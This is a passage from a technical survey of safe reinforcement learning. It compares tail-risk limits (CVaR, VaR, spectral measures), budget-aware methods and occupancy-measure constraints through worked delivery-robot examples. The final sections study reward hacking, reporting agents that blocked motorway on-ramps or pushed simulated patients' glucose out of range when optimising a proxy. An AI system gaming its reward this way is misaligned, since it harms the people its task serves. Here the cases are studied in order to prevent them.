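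That example shows how often single episodes can exceed a limit that the average meets, though the excess is only 0.05. Route C shows how large the excess can be. A limit on the worst episodes should account for both the frequency and the size of the excess.

### The average of the worst tenth

Over a large number of trips, the value at risk, VaR_α, is roughly the episode cost C at which the worst fraction α begins. More exactly, it is the smallest cost that at least a fraction 1−α of trips do not exceed. The conditional value at risk, CVaR_α, is the average cost over the worst fraction α. It equals the ordinary mean when α = 1 and approaches the highest possible cost as α shrinks. Both measures come from finance.

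Every trip on route B costs 2, so the worst tenth also averages 2. On route C, the bad trips cost 20 each and make up 5% of all trips, so they fill half of the worst tenth. The other half costs nothing, so CVaR_0.1 is ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10. The value at risk, VaR_0.1, is 0 on route C because bad trips don't affect it if they are rarer than one in ten.

| Route | Return | Mean cost | VaR_0.1 | CVaR_0.5 | CVaR_0.1 | CVaR_0.05 |
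|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

If the manager limits CVaR_0.1 to 2, routes A and B qualify, and B has the higher return. No fixed penalty per step in the yard could select B. Randomising between routes doesn't improve on B. A robot that takes route C on 20% of its trips and route A on the rest just meets the limit, with a return of 6.8, and mixing any amount of C into B breaks the limit.

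The result depends on α. At α = 0.5, route C's worst half averages 2, so C meets the same limit and is chosen. CVaR is still an average, though only over the worst trips, so the mixture that takes route C on 20% of trips meets the limit even though one trip in a hundred includes 20 steps in the yard.

Papers define α differently. Here it is always the fraction of worst episodes, but some authors use it for the remaining fraction, so their CVaR_0.9 is CVaR_0.1 here. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022) uses both conventions within a few lines of each other.

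The definition of CVaR can also cause errors. Yang, Simão and colleagues define it as the mean cost of episodes at or above the value at risk, while *TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) averages only those above it. The two definitions agree when costs are smoothly distributed. On route C, however, where the value at risk is 0, the first gives 1 and the second gives 20, and neither is the average of the worst tenth. This matters in practice because costs in safe reinforcement learning are often exactly zero on most episodes.

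A formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev handles such cases correctly:

CVaR_α(C) = min over t of { t + E[(C − t)₊] / α }

Here t is a trial threshold, and (C − t)₊ is the amount by which the cost exceeds t, or zero if it does not. The expectation averages this excess over all episodes, and dividing by α turns this into an average over only the worst fraction α. If more than a fraction α of episodes exceed t, raising t slightly reduces the second term by more than t rises, so the total falls. If fewer than α exceed it, raising t increases the total. The minimum is therefore at the value at risk, where the threshold plus the average excess equals the average cost of the worst fraction. For route C and α = 0.1, the expression equals 10 + t/2 for t between 0 and 20, so its minimum is 10, at t = 0.

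### What other measures react to

CVaR is one of several ways to turn a distribution of costs into a single number, and the choice changes how the routes compare.

| Measure of episode cost | A | B | C | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0 | 2 | 20 | yes |
| Probability of more than 5 costly steps | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | no |
| Exponential utility, θ = 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 2.8 | no |
| VaR_0.1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | no |
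| CVaR_0.1 | 0 | 2 | 10 | yes |
| Spectral: half mean, half CVaR_0.1 | 0 | 2 | 5.5 | yes |

The worst case depends only on the highest possible cost, so route C would still score 20 if only one in a million of its trips were bad. The probability of exceeding a budget ignores the size of the overrun, so six steps in the yard count the same as a hundred. It also depends heavily on the budget. With a budget of 1 instead of 5, route B exceeds it on every trip.

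Exponential utility scores a policy with cost C by log E[exp(θC)] / θ. It uses the whole cost distribution but gives rapidly growing weight to high costs. Near θ = 0 the score is almost the mean, so route C looks safer than route B. The order reverses at a θ of about 0.07, and at θ = 0.5 route C scores 14. Few managers could say which θ they want, whereas "the worst tenth of trips" has a plain meaning.

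Spectral risk measures average all the quantiles of the cost, with weights that never decrease as the cost rises. CVaR is the case that gives equal weight to the worst fraction α and none to the rest. Optimised certainty equivalents generalise Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) writes them for losses as the minimum over t of t + E[g(C − t)]. Setting g(x) = x₊/α gives CVaR, and g(x) = (exp(θx) − 1)/θ gives exponential utility. Which costs the measure is sensitive to depends on how fast g grows.

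A coherent risk measure meets four conditions. A policy that costs more in every circumstance never has a lower risk, a fixed extra cost raises the risk by that amount, doubling all costs doubles the risk, and the risk of two costs together is never more than the sum of their separate risks. Value at risk fails the last condition. Suppose a site has two yards and the robot has an independent 6% chance of a 20-step stay in each. VaR_0.1 is 0 for either yard alone but 20 for the total, because 11.6% of trips include at least one stay. CVaR_0.1 is 12 for each yard and 20.7 for the total, which is below the sum of 24. Exponential utility fails the doubling condition, and certainty equivalents are coherent only for some choices of g.

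Exponential utility is unusually well suited to avoiding forbidden states. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) aim to keep a system from ever leaving a safe set. Let q be the probability that the next state is safe, given the present state and action. The probability of staying in the set for many steps is an average of products of these q's, and a product is the exponential of a sum of logarithms. Maximising the long-run chance of staying safe is therefore an exponential-utility problem in which each step contributes log q.

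Their algorithm, Q-SCC, has two controllers. The regular controller minimises the average operating cost, and the emergency controller maximises survival against the regular controller's worst action. The regular controller computes its average for a system that stays safe for ever, so if some risk of leaving the safe set remains, its performance estimate omits the runs that failed.

### Why the cost so far matters

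Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, in which the expected cost from a state is the present cost plus the average expected cost from the next states. CVaR does not follow this equation. Suppose the robot on route C learns right after setting off whether the trip is bad. From then on, CVaR_0.1 is 20 on a bad trip and 0 on a good one. The average of these is 0.05 × 20 = 1, but CVaR_0.1 at the start is 10.

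Under a tail limit, the best action may also depend on the costs the agent has already incurred. An agent with no costs so far can take a risk that would push one with high costs into the worst tenth of episodes. Under an expected budget, past costs don't affect the choice because they add the same amount to every option. In a small environment with ten steps and a cost limit of 15, *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared the best policies that use only the present state with policies that also use how high the cost so far is relative to its usual range.

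| Limit of 15 applies to | Best return, state only | Best return, state and cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| CVaR_0.5 | 12.07 | 14.40 |
| CVaR_0.1 | 9.40 | 13.93 |

The extra information is more useful when the limit is stricter, so researchers commonly add the cost so far to the state. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula then reduces the problem, for a fixed threshold t, to limiting the expected value of (C − t)₊. Because the state includes the running total, the agent can treat the excess over t as a cost due at the end of the episode, and the ordinary Bellman equation applies again. The remaining step is to search for the best t.

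### Risk of the whole trip or of each step

A plan can meet a limit on the CVaR of the total at the start of a trip and break the same limit partway through. Suppose a parked lorry blocks the robot's path on one trip in ten, and on one in ten of those trips the detour leads to 20 steps in the yard. That happens on 1% of all trips, so CVaR_0.1 at the start is 0.01 × 20 / 0.1 = 2 and the plan meets the manager's limit. Once the robot reaches the lorry, the chance of a bad trip is 10%, and CVaR_0.1 for the rest of the trip is 20. If the robot applied the same limit again, it would have to abandon the plan. CVaR of the total is therefore not time consistent, a term for criteria that never cause such reversals.

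Reapplying the risk measure at every step makes it time consistent but much stricter. In the example, the robot would first take the worst tenth of outcomes after the lorry, which gives 20, and then the worst tenth of those values at the start, which again gives 20. This in effect limits the worst tenth of the worst tenth. Over many random steps, such a limit approaches the worst case and no longer corresponds to any fraction of trips that a manager could count.

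Lee and colleagues instead apply the risk measure to the occupancy measure, so their CVaR describes the worst fraction of weighted steps rather than of episodes. For a fixed threshold t, each step has a modified reward, so the method can use a standard algorithm such as PPO while it adjusts t and the Lagrange multipliers. They prove the Lagrangian problem is equivalent to the original if, for values of t around the best one, some policy meets every limit with some margin.

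Per-step risk suits costs that vary in severity, such as the force of a collision, but adds almost nothing when costs are 0 or 1. Route B spends 2% of its steps in the yard, so the worst tenth of its steps has an average cost of 0.2. Route C spends 1% there and gets 0.1. Both figures are the mean divided by α, so C again looks safer than B. The occupancy measure does not record whether visits fall on one trip or on many, so no risk measure applied to it can limit the worst trips.

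Attempts to make CVaR of the total follow a recursion have also contained errors. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed tracking a risk level instead of the cost so far. On route C, the level starts at 0.1. All bad trips belong to the worst tenth, so on a bad trip the level rises to 1. On a good trip it falls to 0.053, because the other half of the worst tenth consists of good trips, 5 in every 95 of them. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives the level at any later time as α multiplied by one such adjustment for each step.

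The recursion can fail when the agent also has to choose actions. It finds the best action separately for each possible level and then combines the resulting values, but there may be no single policy that achieves all of them. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives an example in which the recursion calculates a CVaR of 100 for the return, where higher is better, but picks actions whose true CVaR is 0. It also shows that the loss from such mistakes has no upper bound. The method based on a fixed t and the cost so far avoids this problem because each of its steps is an ordinary expected-cost calculation.

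### Learning to limit the tail

A later algorithm by Chow and colleagues (2018) adds the cost so far to the state and adjusts the policy, a multiplier λ and a threshold t during training. The policy maximises return minus λ times the estimated CVaR. λ rises when the CVaR is over its limit, and t rises when the cost exceeds it in more than a fraction α of episodes and falls otherwise. The method is simple, but it estimates the tail of the cost distribution only from sampled episodes and is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum.

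WCSAC, the algorithm of Yang, Simão and colleagues, estimates the distribution of future cost with a neural network, the safety critic. It builds on SAC and uses a Lagrange multiplier to limit CVaR. The first version assumes that costs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean Q and variance V, which gives

CVaR_α = Q + √V × φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse cumulative distribution. At α = 0.1 the factor is 1.75, so the critic adds 1.75 standard deviations to the mean. On route C, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4.36, this gives 8.6 instead of 10. At α = 0.05 it gives 10, only half the true value of 20. The Gaussian assumption therefore fails most where costs are rare and large.

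In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that the Gaussian critic may underestimate cost and add a version based on quantiles. Its network takes a fraction such as 0.9 and estimates the cost that 90% of outcomes stay below. For that fraction, the training loss weights underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, so it is smallest when a tenth of outcomes lie above the estimate. Averaging the estimates for fractions between 1−α and 1 gives CVaR without assuming a shape for the distribution. The critic can learn step by step because the full distribution, unlike CVaR, follows a recursion in which the future cost has the same distribution as the present cost plus the discounted future cost from the next state. The quantile version behaved more cautiously and did better when costs were not Gaussian.

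Kim and Oh's TRC keeps the Gaussian formula but replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a trust region, as in CPO. It estimates the mean and mean square of the cost, which give the variance, and derives an upper bound on the CVaR of any nearby policy. They tested it on three simulated robots with α = 0.125 and a limit of 0.025 on the CVaR of violations per step. Their score divides an episode's reward by one plus its number of violations.

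| Method | Score: point robot | Score: car | Score: four-legged robot | CVaR of violations, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | 12.9 | 15.6 | 11.1 | 0.017, 0.016, 0.019 |
| CPO, expected cost | 8.3 | 12.9 | 6.0 | 0.058, 0.041, 0.056 |
| WCSAC, Gaussian | −0.2 | 5.6 | 10.5 | 0.167, 0.067, 0.009 |

Kim and Oh also used the Gaussian formula to calculate the CVaR values in these results, so a heavy tail could have gone undetected in both the training and the check. Their test on a real wheeled robot, a Jackal, did not depend on the formula. They trained the policies in simulation, where a collision ended the episode but added a cost equal to that of all the remaining steps, so the robot could not lower its total cost by crashing early. They then ran each policy for ten episodes among obstacles. TRC had no collisions and an average reward of 12.5, while CPO collided in four episodes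 and averaged 3.2. WCSAC also had no collisions, but its reward was −0.6, so it did not get any closer to the goal. Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

*Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) presents a single algorithm that can limit CVaR, variance or the probability of bad states. It adds to the objective the logarithm of the difference between the limit and the risk. With a limit of 2, this term is 0 when the risk is 1 but −4.6 when the risk is 1.99, so training strongly favours policies that stay some distance below the limit.

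*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) covers all spectral measures by approximating the weights with a step function, which is equivalent to combining several CVaRs with different α. The policy then needs several thresholds instead of a single t. Adjusting them by gradient steps may lead to a poor local optimum, so the algorithm, SRCPO, learns a probability distribution over candidate thresholds and shifts it towards those that give the best results. SRCPO is proven to converge to an optimum on problems small enough to list every state, a guarantee that earlier algorithms for risk limits lacked.

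On simulated robots, SRCPO had the highest reward among the methods that stayed within their limits. A quantile version of WCSAC earned more reward on some tasks but exceeded the limits. The paper attributes this to averaging the CVaR over individual states, the same error that turns 10 into 1 on route C. To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed the cost accumulated so far from SRCPO's inputs, so the tested version lacked information that the convergence proof relies on.

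### Giving the agent its remaining budget

Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues published in 2022, aims to keep every single episode within budget. The agent's state includes the remaining budget z, which starts at d and changes at each step according to

z ← (z − c) / γ

where c is the cost of the step. Once z is negative, the agent receives a penalty. If the limit for the delivery robot is five steps per trip, an ordinary policy treats the fifth and sixth steps in the yard alike, whereas an agent that sees z can learn to turn back at five. A policy trained on many starting budgets can also follow a new limit without retraining.

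Dividing by γ makes the rule match a limit on discounted cost, but it also inflates the numbers. With γ = 0.99, an untouched budget of 5 grows to 13.7 after 100 steps. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, found that simply subtracting the costs worked much better. Their algorithm, UCP, limits the expected excess over a budget b:

E[ (C − b)₊ ] ≤ ε

Costs below b don't count towards the excess. With b = 5, routes A and B have no excess, and route C has an expected excess of 0.05 × 15 = 0.75. Setting t = b in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula shows that CVaR_α is at most b plus the expected excess divided by α. A single limit on the expected excess therefore bounds CVaR_α for every α.

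In one task, a simulated car drives to goals among hazards. Several versions were trained with a budget of 25, and each was tested for 5,000 episodes.

| What the version limits | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over 25 | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost, budget not in the state | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Mean cost, budget in the state | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
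| Excess, trained on many budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Excess, trained on this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

Showing the agent its budget did not by itself shorten the tail of the cost distribution. Shortening it required limiting the excess, which reduced the return by about 9% compared with the first row. In the third row, the expected excess is 0.094 × 6.4 = 0.6, so the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes is at most 31, compared with at least 46 in the first two rows.

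UCP matched or beat the methods it was compared with on all six speed-limited tasks and clearly beat them on all sixteen navigation tasks. For the speed-limited tasks, the researchers chose the best of four test budgets after training, which most of the other methods did not allow. UCP also works with a separate budget for each kind of danger. In a harder version of the car task, separate budgets for entering hazards, touching vases and knocking them about gave a return of 14.2 and a total cost of 12.5, while a single budget gave a return of 12.5 and a total cost of 17.2.

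### Too few bad trips to learn from

With α = 0.1, only two trips in a batch of 20 belong to the worst tenth. On route C, an estimate of CVaR_0.1 from such a batch is 0 with probability 36%, 10 with probability 38% and 20 with probability 26%. A training algorithm that used these estimates would keep switching between a danger of zero and twice the true amount. Kim and Oh tested the 2018 algorithm of Chow and colleagues and found that its violations fluctuated and its score was about zero, which they attribute to noisy samples. Policies also change during training, so old samples of the worst trips become outdated.

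The off-policy version of TRC reuses old data by correcting for the difference between the old policies and the new one. It allows smaller updates the further the current policy has moved from the stored data. EVO, published in 2025, instead fits a theoretical curve to the highest costs using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics concerned with rare maxima.

Such methods often become too cautious. Untrained agents violate their limit heavily, which can raise WCSAC's multiplier so much that they stop pursuing the task. Kim and Oh explain WCSAC's low scores this way. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a navigation task, EVO kept 98.8% of episodes within the limit but had a return of 3.7, compared with 19.2 for CPO, which kept only 26% within it.

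SteinGate measures how far the costs of recent episodes depart from a distribution the designer considers acceptable, which avoids estimating the tail. It first divides each cost by the limit and counts everything over the limit as 1. For these scaled costs, the designer specifies the smallest acceptable share of zero-cost episodes, the largest acceptable share of violations and a smooth curve for the costs in between. If the departure is small enough, the next update improves the reward. Otherwise, it only reduces cost.

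In the same navigation task, SteinGate kept 98.7% of episodes within the limit, with a return of 9.8. It also remained safe in another task with only eight episodes per update. In two tasks that involve moving in circles, it earned higher returns than Sauté RL and its successor Simmer, which gradually tightens or relaxes the budget during training. In the two goal-reaching tasks, both of those methods earned more per safe episode than SteinGate, though far fewer of their episodes were safe. Sauté RL stayed within the limit in just 56% of episodes in the first goal-reaching task, although it is designed to keep every episode within budget. Chemingui and colleagues write that SteinGate consistently earned more than both methods, but their results support this only for the two circle tasks.

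The designer should choose the description as carefully as a limit. Suppose the limit is 5 and the description requires at least 60% zero-cost trips and at most 2% violations. Route C exceeds the maximum violation rate by 3 percentage points. Route B never violates the limit but falls 60 points short on zero-cost trips, so SteinGate would treat it as further from safe than Route C. SteinGate also counts every violation as 1, so it limits how often the robot exceeds five steps in the yard but counts a trip with 20 steps there the same as one with six.

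### Tail limits for language models

For a language model, the worst episodes are the most harmful or least helpful answers. The limit in Safe RLHF applies only to expected harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the trained model meets that limit with high probability. This guarantee only addresses uncertainty about the average, so a model that gives a few very harmful answers can still meet the limit.

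*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains on CVaR instead and tests the models on changing the sentiment of text and reducing toxicity. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), the model produces several answers to a prompt, and training improves the average reward of the worst fraction α. CVaR covers the low tail here because higher rewards are better. The reward includes a deduction for drifting from the original model. Nine answers that score 1 and one that scores −9 have the same mean as ten answers that score 0, but their CVaR_0.1 is −9 rather than 0.

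This objective takes the worst answers to each prompt separately, so it does not give extra weight to rare prompts for which nearly every answer is harmful. It also has the same shortage of samples, since with eight answers per prompt the worst tenth is less than one answer.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares whole distributions of harm. It requires the trained model to be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of harm, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. If this condition holds, every quantile of harm is at most as high as the reference model's, and so is every spectral risk measure, including CVaR for every α, so the designer doesn't have to choose α. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* calls the method RAD and describes it as using optimal transport, which measures how far probability has to move to turn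 one distribution into another.

In many pairs of policies, neither dominates the other. For example, route B is more likely than route C to spend at least one step in the yard, but less likely to spend more than five. Requiring dominance also allows the trained model to be as dangerous as the reference. If the reference model gives dangerous instructions in 2% of its answers, the trained model may do so equally often.

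## Steering the distribution of visited states

RAD compares a language model's whole distribution of harm with that of a reference model. Designers can make a similar comparison for the states an agent visits. They then control the occupancy measure, the share of time a policy spends in each state. A limit on expected cost constrains only one weighted sum of these shares. Other methods act on the shares directly by training a policy to match a target distribution, capping the share of each state separately, or keeping the policy close to one that people already trust.

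Reinforcement learning algorithms need a reward for each step, which a distance between two distributions does not provide. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) uses a general solution. Suppose the designer wants to increase a smooth function F of the shares. A small change in the policy changes each share slightly, and F changes by roughly the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the derivative of F with respect to that share. This sum has the same form as an expected return, so the derivative can serve as the reward for the next update. The algorithm recalculates the derivative after every update because the shares have changed.

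### Matching a target

In State Marginal Matching, an exploration method by Lee and colleagues, the designer chooses a target distribution p*(s). Training then minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy's own distribution ρ(s) and the target:

KL(ρ‖p*) = Σ ρ(s) log( ρ(s) / p*(s) )

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Its derivative gives a per-step pseudo-reward of log p*(s) − log ρ(s), up to a constant. This pseudo-reward is positive in states the agent visits less often than the target distribution specifies and negative in states it visits more often.

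Lee and colleagues suggest that a roboticist might give dangerous states a small target probability in any task. Suppose the target for the forklift yard is 0.1% of steps. A robot that spends 1% of its steps there gets a pseudo-reward of log(0.001/0.01) = −2.3 for each of those steps, so it learns to enter less often. But if its share falls to 0.01%, the pseudo-reward becomes +2.3, and the robot learns to go back. A target of zero removes this bonus and makes the pseudo-reward in the yard minus infinity. If random disturbances sometimes push the robot into the yard under every policy, then every policy has an infinite divergence from the target, and the objective cannot rank them.

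The agent does not know ρ, so a second network, the density model, estimates it from visited states. The policy seeks out states to which the density model assigns low probability, and the density model is then updated on the states the policy visits. These updates can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so each network trains against the average of the other's past versions. The method therefore returns a collection of policies from different stages of training, and the agent draws one at random for each episode. The collection as a whole matches the target, but individual policies need not. With a 1% target for the yard, a collection of 100 policies could match it if 99 never entered the yard and one spent its whole episode there.

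Wolf and colleagues avoid using a collection of policies. Their agent spreads its visits across states as evenly as possible, subject to a limit on expected cost or on the KL divergence from a reference policy. They prove that, for problems with finitely many states, the last policy in training is nearly optimal and nearly meets the limit.

### Matching instead of maximising

One argument in AI alignment research is that matching a target distribution is generally safer than maximising reward. The target is proportional to exp(r(s)), where r(s) is the reward function. Minimising the KL divergence from this target is the same as maximising expected reward plus the entropy of the visited states, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its time. If many states are nearly as good as the best one, a matching agent visits all of them, whereas a maximiser settles on the one with the highest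 score. When the reward function is imperfect, that state's score is also the most likely to be due to an error.

This works for small mistakes. Suppose 100 states correctly have a reward of 8, and one bad state has a reward of 10 by mistake. A maximiser that can stay in the bad state will spend all its time there, while the matching agent will spend e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 100e⁸), or 6.9%, of its time there. But the target depends exponentially on the reward, so if the mistaken reward is 20 instead of 10, the matching agent will spend 99.9% of its time there.

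Even with a correct reward, matching the target distribution requires some visits to dangerous states. Suppose an agent can divide its time between a safe state with a reward of 0 and a dangerous one with a reward of −5. An agent that maximises reward never enters the dangerous state, but the target distribution assigns that state e⁻⁵/(1 + e⁻⁵), or about 0.7%, of the agent's time. On a 100-step delivery trip, that is about 0.7 steps, more than the half step in the yard that the manager allows. These visits lower the expected reward by 0.033 but raise entropy by 0.040, so the matching agent gains from them. If there are ten times as many dangerous states as safe ones, the dangerous states' share rises to 6.3%.

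The incentive to visit the single dangerous state is weak. An agent that never visits it scores only 0.0067 below the optimum, a difference that may be too small to affect training in practice. The designer can also double all the rewards, which cuts the dangerous state's share of visits to 0.0045%. But this makes the agent more like a maximiser, and in the example with the mistaken reward of 10, it raises the bad state's share from 6.9% to 35%.

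Favouring high entropy also discourages some imagined AI catastrophes, such as a world converted entirely into paperclips, because they contain so little variety. But other disasters increase variety. For example, the rubble of a collapsed building can lie in many more arrangements than the bricks of a standing one.

### Capping the visits to each state

With a cap, the agent loses nothing by staying away from danger. Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set limits on the density of each state, ρ(s) = Σ γ^t P(s_t = s), which is the expected discounted number of visits. It equals the occupancy measure without the factor 1−γ. The agent maximises its return subject to

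ρ_min(s) ≤ ρ(s) ≤ ρ_max(s), for every state s

For a dangerous state, the designer sets the lower limit, ρ_min, to zero. A positive lower limit is useful in other cases, such as a simulation in which a drone sprays pesticide on five areas of farmland and each area needs a density within a certain range.

The algorithm gives every state two multipliers, σ₊ for the upper limit and σ₋ for the lower one. It trains the agent by ordinary reinforcement learning on the modified reward

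r(s,a) + σ₋(s) − σ₊(s)

It then measures the new policy's density and updates each multiplier as it would the Lagrange multiplier for a cost budget. Training stops when every state's density is within its limits and every limit with a positive multiplier is met exactly. Qin and colleagues prove that under these conditions, the best policy for the modified reward is also the best within the density limits. They describe this as a duality between densities and Q-functions, which give the expected future reward of taking an action in a state. Chen and Ames (2019), in *Duality between density function and value function*, had shown a similar result for value functions, which give the expected future reward of a state, when the designer knows how the system moves.

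A CMDP budget is a special case of a constraint on state density, because expected cost is the sum of each state's density multiplied by its cost. Conversely, a cap on a single state's density is a CMDP budget with a cost of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Capping 10,000 states separately therefore requires 10,000 budgets. Standard methods would need a cost estimate for each, and a continuous state space would require infinitely many.

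Separate caps for each location suit crowding problems. In the main case study, electric vehicles drive to their destinations through a map of Manhattan with 1,024 junctions and 137 charging stations. Each vehicle must keep its battery above a minimum, which encourages long charging stops, but each station has a cap on vehicle density. CPO and two other methods that limit expected cost exceeded the caps, even though the researchers had converted the caps into cost limits for them. The density method stayed within the caps and had the highest reward.

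For the forklift yard, the right cap is less obvious. Suppose the designer divides the yard into 20 positions and allows each an average of 0.05 visits per trip. If route C's bad trips pass through all 20 positions, one step at a time, each position averages 20/20 × 0.05 = 0.05 visits per trip and the route complies. If the robot stops in one position for 20 steps, that position averages 1 visit per trip and the route breaks the cap, although the robot spends just as long among the forklifts. Qin and colleagues present density limits as a way to avoid designing cost functions, but the designer still has to choose the limits and decide how finely to divide the space.

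The algorithm can also fail to meet its stopping condition. With a cap of half a step for the whole yard, the delivery robot alternates between routes A and C, as it does with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, and neither route meets the cap exactly. The convergence theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the objective is strongly convex and so has a single best solution. Return is a weighted sum of densities, which is not strongly convex, so the designer has to add a term that is. Qin and colleagues also report occasional violations early in training.

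### Staying near a trusted policy

Setting targets and caps requires knowing which states are dangerous. A trusted reference policy can supply some of that knowledge indirectly. If human drivers never take a delivery cart along the edge of a loading dock, a robot whose occupancy measure stays close to theirs will also keep away from the edge, even if nobody listed it as dangerous.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for this approach. The designer trains the agent on a proxy reward, while the true reward, which nobody has written down, also includes the dangers that the proxy omits. The two have a correlation of r over the states and actions of the reference policy. Reward hacking, in their definition, means that optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference. They measure the distance between policies by the χ² divergence of their occupancy measures:

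χ²(μ_π‖μ_ref) = Σ ( μ_π(s,a) − μ_ref(s,a) )² / μ_ref(s,a)

To see where the guarantee comes from, scale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1−r²) times an error, where the error also has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. A new policy changes the average of all these quantities. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can raise the average error by at most √χ². Any gain in the proxy beyond √(1−r²) × √χ² must therefore come from the true reward, which gives

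gain in true reward ≥ ( gain in proxy − √((1−r²)χ²) ) / r

With a correlation of r = 0.8, the true reward certainly improves if the proxy gains more than 0.6√χ². The same inequality limits the proxy's gain to √χ², so an improvement is guaranteed only for gains between these two values. With r = 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.95√χ² and this range becomes very narrow.

Following the bound, the agent is trained to maximise its proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1−r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, interprets λ as keeping the policy closer to the reference when the correlation is weak. Calculating λ requires an estimate of r, and therefore some information about the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour.

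The χ² divergence contains the ratio of two occupancy measures, and neither is known in a large environment. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of imitation learning, explains how a classifier can estimate the ratio. The classifier is trained on equal numbers of samples from both policies to predict which policy each sample came from. If the new policy spends 2% of its steps in the yard and the reference policy 1%, an ideal classifier attributes a sample from the yard to the new policy with probability 2/3. That gives odds of 2 to 1, the ratio of the two shares. Laidlaw and colleagues alternate between training such a classifier, a network called the discriminator, and training the policy. At each step, they subtract λ/√χ² times the estimated ratio from the proxy reward.

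### States the reference never visits

The guarantee applies only if the new policy never takes a state-action pair that the reference never takes. Otherwise the formula divides by zero, and both the χ² and KL divergences are infinite. The two differ in how fast they grow as the share of steps the reference spends on such a pair approaches zero. Suppose the site has two states, the yard and everywhere else. Route B spends 2% of its steps in the yard, and its divergence from four possible references is as follows:

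| Reference's share of steps in the yard | χ² | √χ² | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 1.99 | 0.086 |
| 0.0001% | 400 | 20 | 0.178 |
| 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

When the reference policy's share of visits to a state falls from 0.01% to 0.0001%, √χ² grows tenfold but KL only doubles. A KL-regularised agent can therefore end up in states that the reference policy almost never visits, if the proxy reward there is high enough.

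An infinite penalty applies equally to every state the reference never visited, whether safe or dangerous. If the reference never used a safe shortcut behind the warehouse, the agent is penalised as heavily for taking it as for entering the loading dock. In practice, the discriminator's output is finite even where the true ratio is infinite, so the agent receives a large finite penalty whose size depends on how the network was trained.

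### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

Developers of language models usually keep a trained model close to its starting point by penalising the KL divergence between the two models' action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, for a single answer to a prompt, this is equivalent to penalising the divergence between their occupancy measures. The two penalties differ over many steps because small differences in actions add up.

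Suppose a reference policy moves a robot left or right along a corridor with equal probability, and a new policy moves it right 55% of the time. The KL divergence between their actions is 0.005 at every step. After 100 steps, the chance that the robot is at least 30 positions to the right is about 0.2% under the reference policy and nearly 3% under the new one. After 10,000 steps, the robot is about 1,000 positions to the right on average under the new policy, while under the reference policy it is rarely more than 200 from the start.

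Something similar happened in a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the agent chose insulin doses and the proxy reward overweighted the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step had similar action probabilities, but it took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs at the best-performing λ, with glucose and traffic rewards in thousands.

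| Training | Glucose | Traffic | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Proxy, no regularisation | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| Proxy, action KL | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 |
| Proxy, state-action occupancy χ² | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 |

In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed. Without regularisation, the agent's cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps so that everyone else could drive faster. In the pandemic task, the agent set lockdown rules, and the proxy left out their political cost.

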